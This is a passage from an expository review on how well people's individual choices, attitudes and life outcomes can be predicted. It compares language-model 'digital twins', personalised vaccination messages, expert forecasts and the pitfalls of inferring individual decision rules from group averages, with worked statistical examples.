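Other critics object to calling Centaur a step towards a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar criticism, though it calls Psych-101 a valuable resource.

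Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms. Pirolli notes that in the *Nature* version they had already toned down the preprint's claim to have found the first true unified model of cognition. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), whose first author is also Binz, introduces a larger dataset called Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. According to Oh and Gobet, the paper's main finding is that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes it behave less like people. Psych-201 covers many more experiments, but each person still appears in only one.

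### Digital twins

Researchers can get around this limit by collecting many different answers from the same people. In this work, a digital twin is a language model given one person's survey or interview answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The model usually needs no further training.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of people by giving GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, all of each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Then 1,784 of these people took part in one or more of 19 new studies, and their twins answered the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job.

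Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins. This shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

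| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation in the second row is above zero because some people saw different versions of a question.)

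The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They improved the correlation, but it remained low.

Forecasts can reach an accuracy of 0.75 even if they hardly distinguish one person from another. An example with four people and a scale from 1 to 7 shows how.

| Person | Real answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
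| Anna | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| David | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Model 1 is off by half a point on average, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6 = 0.92. But its correlation with the real answers is zero, because it predicts the same pair of answers for Anna and Ben as for Carla and David. Model 2 is off by two points for every person, so its accuracy is 0.67, but its correlation is 1. A forecast of 5.5 for everybody would also have an accuracy of 0.92. When most people give similar answers, any forecast near the middle of those answers has high accuracy.

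One of the real outcomes, how little control people felt they had, came close to this. With demographic facts alone, accuracy was 0.892 and the correlation was 0.105. Using all the person's answers raised the correlation to 0.555 but accuracy only to 0.907.

### Twins compared with the average baseline

The average of other people's answers is not among Peng and colleagues' benchmarks, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Measure everything in standard deviations of people's answers, so that the average baseline has an MSE of 1. Let b be the gap between the twins' average and the people's, k the standard deviation of the twins' answers, and r the correlation. The MSE of the twins is then

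b² + 1 + k² − 2rk.

The typical b was 0.352 and the typical r was 0.197. The formula gives the lowest error when k equals r, and that error is 0.124 + 1 − 0.039 = 1.085. For a question with these values, the twins' error would therefore be at least 8% higher than the average baseline's, however much the twins' answers varied.

A forecaster who already knew the average could make better use of the twins by correcting their average and shrinking the differences between them. This would reduce the baseline's error by r², or about 4%.

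The twins are more useful when nobody has answered the question yet. Their squared error in predicting the average is 0.124, about what one would expect from averaging the answers of eight people. Peng and colleagues round this to ten. In the choice contests' terms, the twins have an ENO of 8 to 10.

Newer models did not change the results much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the survey data. The highest correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers switched off. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT-4.1, perhaps because the questions were so different from the experiments in Psych-101.

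### Interviews with a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) found larger benefits from personal information, at least on some questions. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a standard survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

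The main simulations in the latest version of the paper, from 2026, use Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Park and colleagues kept the questions they were predicting out of the model's input. They also dropped test questions that overlapped substantially with other survey questions or with the interview. The table shows how often each forecast matched a person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

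| Forecast | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees with demographic facts and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model trained on other people's answers, with the same input | 75.2% |
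| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing the person clearly helped here. Claude beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, compared with about four for the models of syllogistic reasoning. The decision trees did about as well as Claude, so most of the gain seems to come from the information about the person rather than anything special about language models. But unlike Claude, the trees had to learn from other people's answers to the question they were predicting.

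As with repeated lottery choices, a forecaster could in principle exceed the retest figure of 79.5%. If every question had two options and everyone were equally consistent, a forecaster who knew each person's usual answer would be right about 88% of the time.

Attitudes are probably easier to predict than lottery choices because a person's attitudes are related to one another. Someone's views on religion, for example, are a good guide to their views on family life. An interview can also state or imply the answer. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one question in ten and give a basis for inferring about four in ten. For instance, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of this information must be repetitive, since randomly removing 80% of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

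Park and colleagues' results may differ from Peng and colleagues' for a similar reason. Peng and colleagues' participants took part in new studies on topics that the original 500 questions often did not cover, while Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from other attitudes and from conversations about the same parts of life. The two teams also used different models and measures.

### Games for real money

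The economic games are closer to the choices in the earlier contests, and the interviews did not help predict what people chose in them. In the games, people decided, for example, how much money to give to a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner. Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average gap between forecast and choice.

Claude's predictions were off by 0.29 when it was given the interview and survey answers, and by 0.27 when it was given only demographic facts. Predicting the sample's average for everyone was off by 0.28. The simulated choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, and adding more information about the person did not correct this.

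Noise in people's choices cannot be the whole explanation. When people chose again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by only 0.21 on average. If people had no lasting differences, a person's second choice would predict their first no better than a stranger's choice would, and the average gap would be at least 0.28, the average baseline's gap. So the participants had stable habits in these games, but Claude could not find them from either two hours of conversation or a long survey. Observing how someone plays one of the games might reveal more about how they play the others.

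The smaller language model had an error of 0.24 after training on other people's choices. It gave nearly everyone the same forecast, so this result is little evidence that it can predict individuals. It could still beat the population average because the median, not the mean, minimises the average absolute gap between a single forecast and people's choices.

### Predicting how a person will react to something new

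A person's reaction to a changed situation may be harder to predict than their current opinion. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere tested this with HugAgent, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu (*麻省理工等提出HugAgent*, 2026). They interviewed 54 people about universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing, and asked language models to predict the participants' current views and their answers in new hypothetical situations.

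The best model correctly predicted 77.6% of people's current views. For new situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at 68.6%, while people gave the same answers 85.7% of the time when asked again after two weeks. The interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%, but longer interviews did not always help. One smaller model's accuracy on new situations fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as it received more of the interview.

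On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49.4% of the time about whether a person's view would change. When it predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. An interview may show what matters to people but not how strong a reason they would need to change their minds. With only 54 participants, small differences between these figures could be due to chance.

### Carrying traits from one task to another

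A different approach is to summarise how a person behaves in one task and use the summary to predict their behaviour in another. In *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer*, Higashi trained one neural network to compress each person's behaviour into a short list of numbers. A second network used that list to predict the person's behaviour under other conditions. In one experiment, people made two or three decisions in a row to reach a reward. In the other, they identified handwritten digits that were easy or difficult, with an emphasis on either speed or accuracy.

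The method predicted people's choices better than the models Higashi compared it with. It predicted a person's choices less well when it used someone else's summary, and the error grew as the two summaries became less alike. The summaries therefore contain information about individuals.

This does not show that they beat an average, because the summary of an unusual stranger could easily be worse than no summary. One reviewer asked for a comparison with the same kind of network without the personal summary. Higashi added a network trained on the person's own data from the first condition, which the new method beat. But that network was not trained on data from the second condition, so the comparison does not isolate what the summary adds.

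The reviewers also pointed out that Higashi had tested transfer between two versions of one task, not between different tasks, and Higashi narrowed the claim from transfer "across tasks" to transfer "across task conditions". Asano and colleagues tried more directly to show transfer across tasks with Cross-Centaur, a model they trained on the same people's choices in 12 tasks.

Personality questionnaires might provide a summary of a person that works for any task. In *Decoding the Human Factor*, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) tested this with data that OMGene AI Lab had collected through its own app. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to predict how people answered multiple-choice questions about conflicts, risks and trust, most of which had five options. The model was given a description of the situation and the person's scores on between 5 and 74 traits.

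Given the five traits that personality psychologists use most often, the trained model was right 48% of the time, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 46%. The trained model's accuracy rose to 56% with ten traits and 62% with 20, then stopped rising. Claude, which had no training on these data, did not improve with more traits.

Yellin and colleagues conclude that training lets a model use richer profiles. But the model could instead have learned how the owner of each profile tends to answer, without learning much about what the traits mean. The researchers held back a quarter of the situations for testing but not a separate group of people, so the model could have seen the same person's answers to other situations during training, and a long enough profile identifies that person. If each trait had three levels, five traits would give only 243 different profiles for a planned 2,500 participants,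 but 20 traits would give about 3.5 billion.

That would still be a way to predict people from their past answers, perhaps a good one, but it would not work for a new person who had only filled in the questionnaire. Testing the model on people outside the training data would show which explanation is right.

### Matching a population without matching its members

Many users of simulated people want to know how opinions are spread across a population and don't need to predict any particular person's answers. Model 1 in the example above would suit them because it produces two answers of 5 and two of 6, the same as the real group, even though it cannot distinguish Anna from David.

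The best predictions for individuals can also misrepresent the group. If 60% of a group would answer yes to a question and nothing distinguishes its members, the best guess for each of them is yes, but combining these guesses would give 100% yes. Drawing each answer at random, with a 60% chance of yes, would roughly restore the 60/40 split, but fewer guesses would be right for the individual, as with the random draws in the models that Sharma and Dutt tested.

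Simulated answers tend to vary too little. In Peng and colleagues' study, the simulated twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' survey data, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of the real one when the model was given demographic facts, and 87% when it was given the interview and survey answers. More information about each person therefore also made the spread more realistic, though Park and colleagues warn that accurate forecasts for individuals do not guarantee an accurate picture of the population.

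Pollsters have found similar problems. Smith (2026) reports in the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith's companion analysis, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

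One remedy is to ask a model for probabilities instead of a single answer. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten AI models of a new class that return a probability for each option on a fixed list. It compared them with eight language models on a survey of household spending, several economic games and a field experiment on the labour market. In all three settings, the best new models reproduced the variation in people's answers more closely than the language models did, although the best new models were worse at predicting the most common choice in the games. These results concern predictions about populations rather than individuals.

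## Life outcomes and personalised messages outside the laboratory

Most of the forecasts so far concerned what a person would choose or say within minutes or weeks. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a contest in longer-range forecasting, the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers used data from a child's first nine years to predict how the child and the family would be doing when the child was 15.

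The data come from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned parents, teachers and children, visited the children's homes, and tested their vocabulary and reading. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families and the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. Contestants had to predict the outcomes for the other half, and 160 teams submitted valid entries.

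The six outcomes were the child's grade average and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's layoff and participation in job training. None of these is a single choice. Landlords decide on evictions and employers on layoffs, while grades reflect hundreds of small decisions by the child and some by teachers. Poor forecasts of these outcomes are therefore not direct evidence that people's choices are hard to predict.

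### Scores in the Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik and colleagues scored each entry by how much it improved on predicting the same average for every family:

R² = 1 − (MSE of the forecasts) / (MSE of predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the average scores 0. That average comes from the families whose outcomes the contestants could see. On this scale, every entry in the individual track of the 2018 choice contest would have scored below 0, though the best would have been only slightly below.

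*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Because the score uses squared errors, even a score of 0.23 means the typical error was still √0.77, or 88%, of the error from making the same forecast for everyone.

For yes-or-no outcomes, if the probabilities are well calibrated, R² also equals the gap in average forecast between families that experience the event and families that don't. About 6% of the training families were evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. With an R² of 0.05, the average forecast would be about 11% for families that were later evicted and about 6% for the rest.

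The organisers also fitted a simple regression with four predictors: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all recorded when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something closely related, at age nine. The best entries predicted only somewhat more accurately than this regression, and many others predicted less accurately.

The entries also made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two entries that differed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so combining entries did little to improve accuracy. They tended to be wrong about the same families, mostly those with unusually high or low outcomes.

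### Why the outcomes were hard to predict

The organiser Sara McLanahan said the explanation was either luck or important variables that social scientists' theories had left out (Princeton SPIA, 2020). To look for such causes, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. The researchers focused on grades and deliberately included many children whose grades the most accurate entry had predicted badly.

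Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among families with identical values on every variable the forecaster has. It sets the noise ceiling for those variables. Learning error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the true average for such families. It arises because the forecaster has to estimate that average from limited data.

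The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Grades in the table run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Child | Forecast | Actual | What the data did not contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | After she turned nine, her father died and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent one term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games |
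| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents and aunt helped her mother |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the lowest of the survey's four answers could express |

Charles's case is the closest to choice noise. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs again, so the same forecast might have been about right for a different school term.

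Such explanations are easier to find afterwards than to use in a forecast. Other children lose a parent without failing at school, and an interviewer who looks for the cause of a bad year will often find one. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this risk by having someone who did not know the child's grades lead each interview. But they interviewed 40 families, many chosen because the forecast had failed, so the interviews can't show how much of the overall error each kind of cause explains. They also did not reveal a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts.

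Learning error may have been large too. If an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and considered only their separate effects and pairwise interactions, the model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 families. Collecting more variables about each family can lower the irreducible error but also makes estimation harder.

Nobody knows how close the best entries came to the lowest achievable error. Fudenberg and colleagues could estimate that error for the Zurich lotteries because well over a hundred students had valued each lottery. Their method would not work here because almost certainly no two families gave the same 12,942 answers.

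### Nearly 500 other outcomes

Outcomes beyond the Challenge's six were also hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same family study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, selected the best on one part of the data and scored it on another.

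The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each selected model with a regression on the single variable most closely related to the outcome in the training data. The median improvement was 0.01.

A few outcomes were much easier to predict:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² with one variable | R² of the selected model |
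|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Child's measured height | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The large improvement for height is less impressive than it looks because the single variable used for comparison was the child's sex. Adding the child's height percentile at age nine was enough to match the selected model. The outcomes in the table change slowly, so an earlier measurement of the same outcome already predicts most of the later value.

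The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) warns about a similar effect in forecasts of scientists' careers. The h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers, is cumulative, so a forecast of it can look accurate without predicting the person's future work.

Cantrell and colleagues also found that composite measures, such as an average of 11 questions about hardship, were more predictable than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Averaging cancels some of the noise in single answers, as averaging five choices did in the 2018 contest.

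A small dataset can predict life outcomes better than a much larger one if it includes the right question. Cantrell and colleagues cite *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large population registers did, mainly because it asked people about their intentions to have children.

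### Choosing a message for each person

Even an accurate forecast about a person may not help decide what to do for them. For example, a clinic that wants more patients to get a flu vaccine can send reminders, but it cannot work out which reminder to send just by predicting who will get vaccinated.

*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) compares choosing a message for each person with sending everyone the message that works best on average. Personalising does better only if people differ in which message works best for them, not just in how strongly they respond.

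Suppose two cities can each send message A or message B. In each city, half the residents are younger and half are older. The table shows the percentage who would get vaccinated.

| | Younger, A | Younger, B | Older, A | Older, B | B for everyone | Best message for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 20 | 24 | 40 | 50 | 37 | 37 |
| City 2 | 26 | 22 | 38 | 48 | 35 | 37 |

In City 1, message B outperforms message A by 4 points among younger people and 10 among older people. B works better for both groups, so personalising gains nothing. In City 2, younger people respond better to A. Sending it to them raises their vaccination rate by 4 points and the city's by 2.

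Knowing people's ages still improves forecasts in City 1, but it does not change which message the city should send. If everyone gets B, predicting 24% for younger people and 50% for older people has an MSE about 7% lower than predicting 37% for everyone.

Shchetkina and Berman's general model has two messages and assumes that people's responses to them follow a normal distribution. Let δ be the better message's average lead, σ the standard deviation of people's responses to one message, and ρ the correlation between a person's responses to the two messages. The difference between a person's two responses then has a standard deviation of

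τ = σ√(2(1 − ρ)),

and the average gain from giving everyone their own best message is

gain = τ × φ(δ/τ) − δ × (1 − Φ(δ/τ)),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve.

With a σ of 10 percentage points, a ρ of 0.8 and a lead of 3 points, the gain is 1.3 points. If ρ rises to 0.95, the gain falls to 0.3 points. People still differ just as much, but those who respond well to one message almost always respond well to the other. Halving σ while keeping ρ at 0.8 would also reduce the gain to 0.3 points. These figures assume that the sender knows exactly how each person would respond to each message, so real gains would be smaller.

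Having more messages to choose from can raise or lower the gain from personalising. A larger set is more likely to include something that suits each person, but it is also more likely to include one message that works so well on average that personalising can hardly improve on it.

### Gains in two vaccination experiments

Shchetkina and Berman applied five personalisation methods to two large experiments led by Katherine Milkman. One sent text messages to Walmart customers, the other to patients with upcoming appointments at two US health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. Shchetkina and Berman trained the methods on 70% of the participants and tested them on the rest. For each method, they looked at the test participants who happened to have received the message the method would have chosen for them.

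| | Walmart | Penn-Geisinger |
|---|---|---|
| People | 689,693 | 74,811 |
| Messages (plus a group that got none) | 22 | 19 |
| Vaccination rate, best single message | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Vaccination rate, personalised, range over five methods | 31.4–32.4% | 32.5–37.3% |
| Largest relative gain | 4% | 18% |

The gain at Walmart, 1.2 percentage points with the best method, could easily be due to chance. The larger gain in the other experiment is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the one method of five that did best on the test data. The other four had relative gains of 3% to 11%. Only about one in 20 test participants had received the message a given method would have chosen, so each estimate is based on about 1,100 people.

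The 5.8-point gain is also suspiciously large, about three times the 1.8-point average effect of sending a message at all.

The general model predicts relative gains of 1% and 18%, which Shchetkina and Berman take as support for the model. But the prediction depends on σ and ρ, which they estimated from the same experiments. For Penn-Geisinger they found a σ of 26.7 points and a ρ of 0.80. These imply a τ of 17 points, which would mean that a typical person's chance of getting vaccinated depends heavily on the wording of a text message.

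A more likely explanation is that the estimate of ρ is too low. Shchetkina and Berman trained a separate model for each message, with only about 2,600 people per message. Errors in these models make a person's responses to different messages look less alike than they are.

The two experiments differed mainly in σ, which was only 7.8 points at Walmart. The health systems had more data on their patients, including past flu vaccinations. When Shchetkina and Berman used only the kinds of data available in both experiments, σ for Penn-Geisinger dropped to 8.9 points. Past vaccination is probably a good guide to future vaccination, much as income at age nine is to income at 15, but it does not by itself show which message a person would respond to.

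Results elsewhere are mixed. Shchetkina and Berman cite studies in which targeting produced large gains, but also a study of free trials in which giving everyone the shortest trial worked better than choosing a length for each customer.

Each person in the vaccination experiments received at most one of the competing interventions. The tests can therefore show that a method works for groups of people with similar records, but not that it found the best message for any one person.

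### How well experts forecast average effects

Researchers who design such messages usually have expectations about which will work. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) tested such expectations with an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. The 18 versions of the task motivated people in different ways, such as payment per point, payment to a charity or comparison with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the average scores in three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15.

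The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and typically missed by 5% of the score. A single expert typically missed by 8%, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the experts. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations or research on the topic were no more accurate than the others.

Online workers forecast the scores much less accurately than the experts did, but they ranked the versions at least as well. The average of their forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average.

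Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the experts' predictions with those of a rule that uses no psychology. The rule draws straight lines between the scores for no payment, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points. A version that treats money for charity like money for oneself had a mean squared error of 34,639, compared with 49,884 for the experts, though the difference could be due to chance.

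Bowen scored the experts individually, which makes them look worse than they would as a group. If averaging their forecasts reduced the squared error in line with DellaVigna and Pope's drop from 8% to 5%, the average would have an MSE of about 19,500 and beat the rule.

In three other sets of experiments, Bowen's benchmark was a forecast that no treatment would have any effect. The first was a large study led by Milkman, which tested 53 programmes to get members of a US gym chain to exercise more and for which 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies made forecasts. The second was the Walmart vaccination experiment. The third was a set of 126 trials by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that use small changes such as rewording a letter to influence behaviour.

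| | Exercise study | Walmart messages | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect forecast | 2.5 more visits a week | 4.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Average effect found | 0.17 more visits a week | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| MSE of the forecasters | 6.02 | 64.24 | 54.59 |
| MSE of forecasting no effect | 0.03 | 4.80 | 7.48 |

The forecasters significantly overestimated the effects of all 53 exercise programmes. Averaging their forecasts would not have fixed this, because the MSE of an average forecast can't be lower than the square of its average bias. That square is 5.4 for the exercise study, 5.8 for the Walmart messages and 11.4 for the nudge-unit trials, in each case higher than the MSE of forecasting no effect. The difference for the Walmart messages is small, and it is uncertain because only 24 people made forecasts.

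Forecasting zero effect for every programme gives a low squared error here because the real effects were small, but it can't help anyone choose among the 53 programmes. Forecasts that overestimate every effect could still rank the programmes well, and scaling them down would correct their size without changing their order.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found both patterns in a much larger collection of 53,298 forecasts from a public prediction platform. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. Expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

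All these forecasts concern the average effect of a new treatment on a large group. Even a perfect forecast would barely improve a prediction about one person. Suppose a message raises a vaccination rate from 29% to 31%. Ignoring the message and predicting 29% for each recipient, instead of 31%, adds only 0.0004 to an MSE of about 0.21. The average effect also doesn't show whether the message persuaded two people in every hundred or made everybody slightly more likely to get vaccinated.

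## Whether a model of the average describes any individual

Theories of choice raise the same question as the vaccination messages. A theory that correctly forecasts that 60% of a group will take a gamble may have captured how each person decides, or it may match the total without describing anyone. The case for doubt has four steps:

1. Theories of choice are about what goes on in a single person.
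2. Most of the evidence for them consists of group choice rates.
3. Many different mixtures of people can produce the same rates.
4. So a theory can fit the rates and still be wrong about every individual.

Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024) note in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* that quantitative laws in psychology usually refer to individuals, although researchers have often tested them on data combined across people.

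*The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* (Regenwetter and Robinson, 2017) describes some common ways of testing a theory on choices pooled across people. For example, researchers count how many choices agree with the theory across all people and problems, or check whether the majority chose as the theory predicts in each problem. Suppose ten people answer ten problems, and each person goes against the theory in a different one. Then 90% of choices agree with the theory, and so does the majority in every problem, but nobody follows the theory throughout. Repeating the experiment with similar people would give the same result.

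If ten people each deviated from the theory once, the theory describes all of them quite well if the deviations were slips, but it is wrong about all ten if each person would deviate in the same problem again.

### Averaged curves

Suppose ten people are offered gambles with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10 francs. Each person always accepts if the possible win is above a fixed threshold and otherwise declines, and the ten thresholds are 11, 13, 15 and so on up to 29. The share of people who accept is 10% for a possible win of 12 francs, 30% for 16, 50% for 20, 70% for 24 and 90% for 28. A model of one typical person who becomes gradually more likely to accept as the possible win grows would fit these shares perfectly.

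The two accounts make different predictions about individuals. If people have thresholds, someone who accepted a gamble with a win of 16 francs is certain to accept one with a win of 20. If everyone shares the same gradual curve and chooses independently each time, the chance that this person accepts the second gamble is only 50%.

The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that a group's average learning curve may not describe any individual in it. If each person goes from guessing to full knowledge in a single trial, but at different times, the average rises gradually, as if each person had learned gradually.

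Averaging can also make a group appear to follow a rival of the theory that describes its members (Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober, 2021, *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences*). Suppose half of a group values money 50% less for every year of delay and the other half 10% less, so that everyone discounts the future at a constant rate. On average, 100 francs is worth 70 francs after one year, 53 after two and 17.5 after ten. The average falls by 30% in the first year but only 10% in the tenth. Researchers often explain such a falling rate by a special preference for the present, but nobody in this group has that preference.

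In studies of fast decisions, researchers often take points on each person's distribution of response times, such as the median, and average them across people. According to *Small is beautiful* (2018), fitting a standard model to these averages usually gives about the same result as fitting it to each person and averaging the estimates. The agreement depends on the shape of the distributions, so *Small is beautiful* still recommends checking individuals.

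### A majority that runs in a circle

Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Reply to Commentaries*, give an example with three people and three options. One person prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each person's preferences are consistent. Any theory that gives a typical person one fixed value for each option cannot reproduce these majorities.

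Knowing one of a person's choices helps to predict the others here. The average baseline gives everyone a 2/3 chance of choosing B over C, for an MSE of 0.222. Someone who prefers B to A must have the ranking B, C, A, and so will choose B over C. For the other two people, the predicted chance is 50%. These predictions lower the MSE by a quarter, to 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.167.

Group rates can still rule out some theories about individuals. A person with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so the percentages of a group holding each one can add up to at most 200%. If each were 70%, the total would be 210%, which no mixture of people with fixed, consistent rankings could produce.

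A theory can allow people to differ a great deal and still be testable. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but all possible mixtures of those rankings cover only about one ten-billionth of the conceivable combinations of choice rates, according to Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang (2022) in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*.

### How many people show the whole pattern

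Some of the best-known evidence against expected utility theory comes from pairs of choices. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version of the Allais paradox, 82% of respondents preferred 2,400 pounds for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. When respondents chose between these, 83% preferred the chance of 2,500. Under expected utility theory, removing the same chance of the same amount from both options can't change a person's preference, so anyone who makes both majority choices violates the theory.

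The two percentages do not show how many people made both choices. If a share a of a group makes the first choice and a share b makes the second, the share that makes both is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. When 60% make each choice, as few as 20% may make both, and the choices of the other 80% may all be consistent with expected utility. The table applies the same reasoning to three sets of published results, using percentages that Regenwetter and colleagues collected.

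| Pattern | Share showing each part | Fewest who show all of it | If the parts are unrelated | Most who show all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices, invented example | 60%, 60% | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Allais paradox, 1979 | 82%, 83% | 65% | 68% | 82% |
| CPT's four attitudes to risk, 1992 | 78–88% | 33% | 48% | 78% |
| The 14 effects that BEAST was built to reproduce | 33–91% | 0% | 0.07% | 33% |

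(The four attitudes are caution about likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk-taking with unlikely gains and likely losses. In their reply, Regenwetter and colleagues mention a case in which 60% of people have each of two properties but only 10% have both, which is impossible.)

The 1979 figures show that most respondents violated expected utility, no matter how their answers overlapped. The argument is much stronger against claims that the same people show many effects.

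The lowest figures are worst cases. In *Assessing the 'paradox' of converging evidence by modeling the joint distribution of individual differences*, Heck notes that similar bounds assume extreme relationships between people's traits, and argues for higher minimums. In *A re-examination of the lower bounds on the 'paradox' of converging evidence*, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2022) reply that Heck's minimums apply only when all the traits are correlated equally and as negatively as possible. Many of the correlations measured for the 14 effects were close to zero, so the figure for unrelated parts is probably a better guide than either extreme. That figure may be too low, because noise in people's choices hides some of the correlation between their tendencies.

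Noise can also make the share of people who choose an option differ from the share who prefer it. In a commentary, David Kellen considered a problem in which 57% chose the predicted option. If everyone chooses against their preference 30% of the time, as he assumed, then 68% prefer that option. Regenwetter and colleagues replied that an error rate of 70% would instead put the share at about a third. Their arithmetic is correct, but people would then usually choose the option they like less, so Kellen's correction is more plausible.

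Counting the people who make both majority choices does not show how many people prefer both options. Suppose 36% make both choices in the invented example. Each person may have fixed preferences, with the preference in one choice unrelated to the preference in the other. Or everyone may prefer both majority options but choose each only 60% of the time. If the experimenter asks again, everyone who made both choices will repeat them in the first case, but only 36% of them will in the second.

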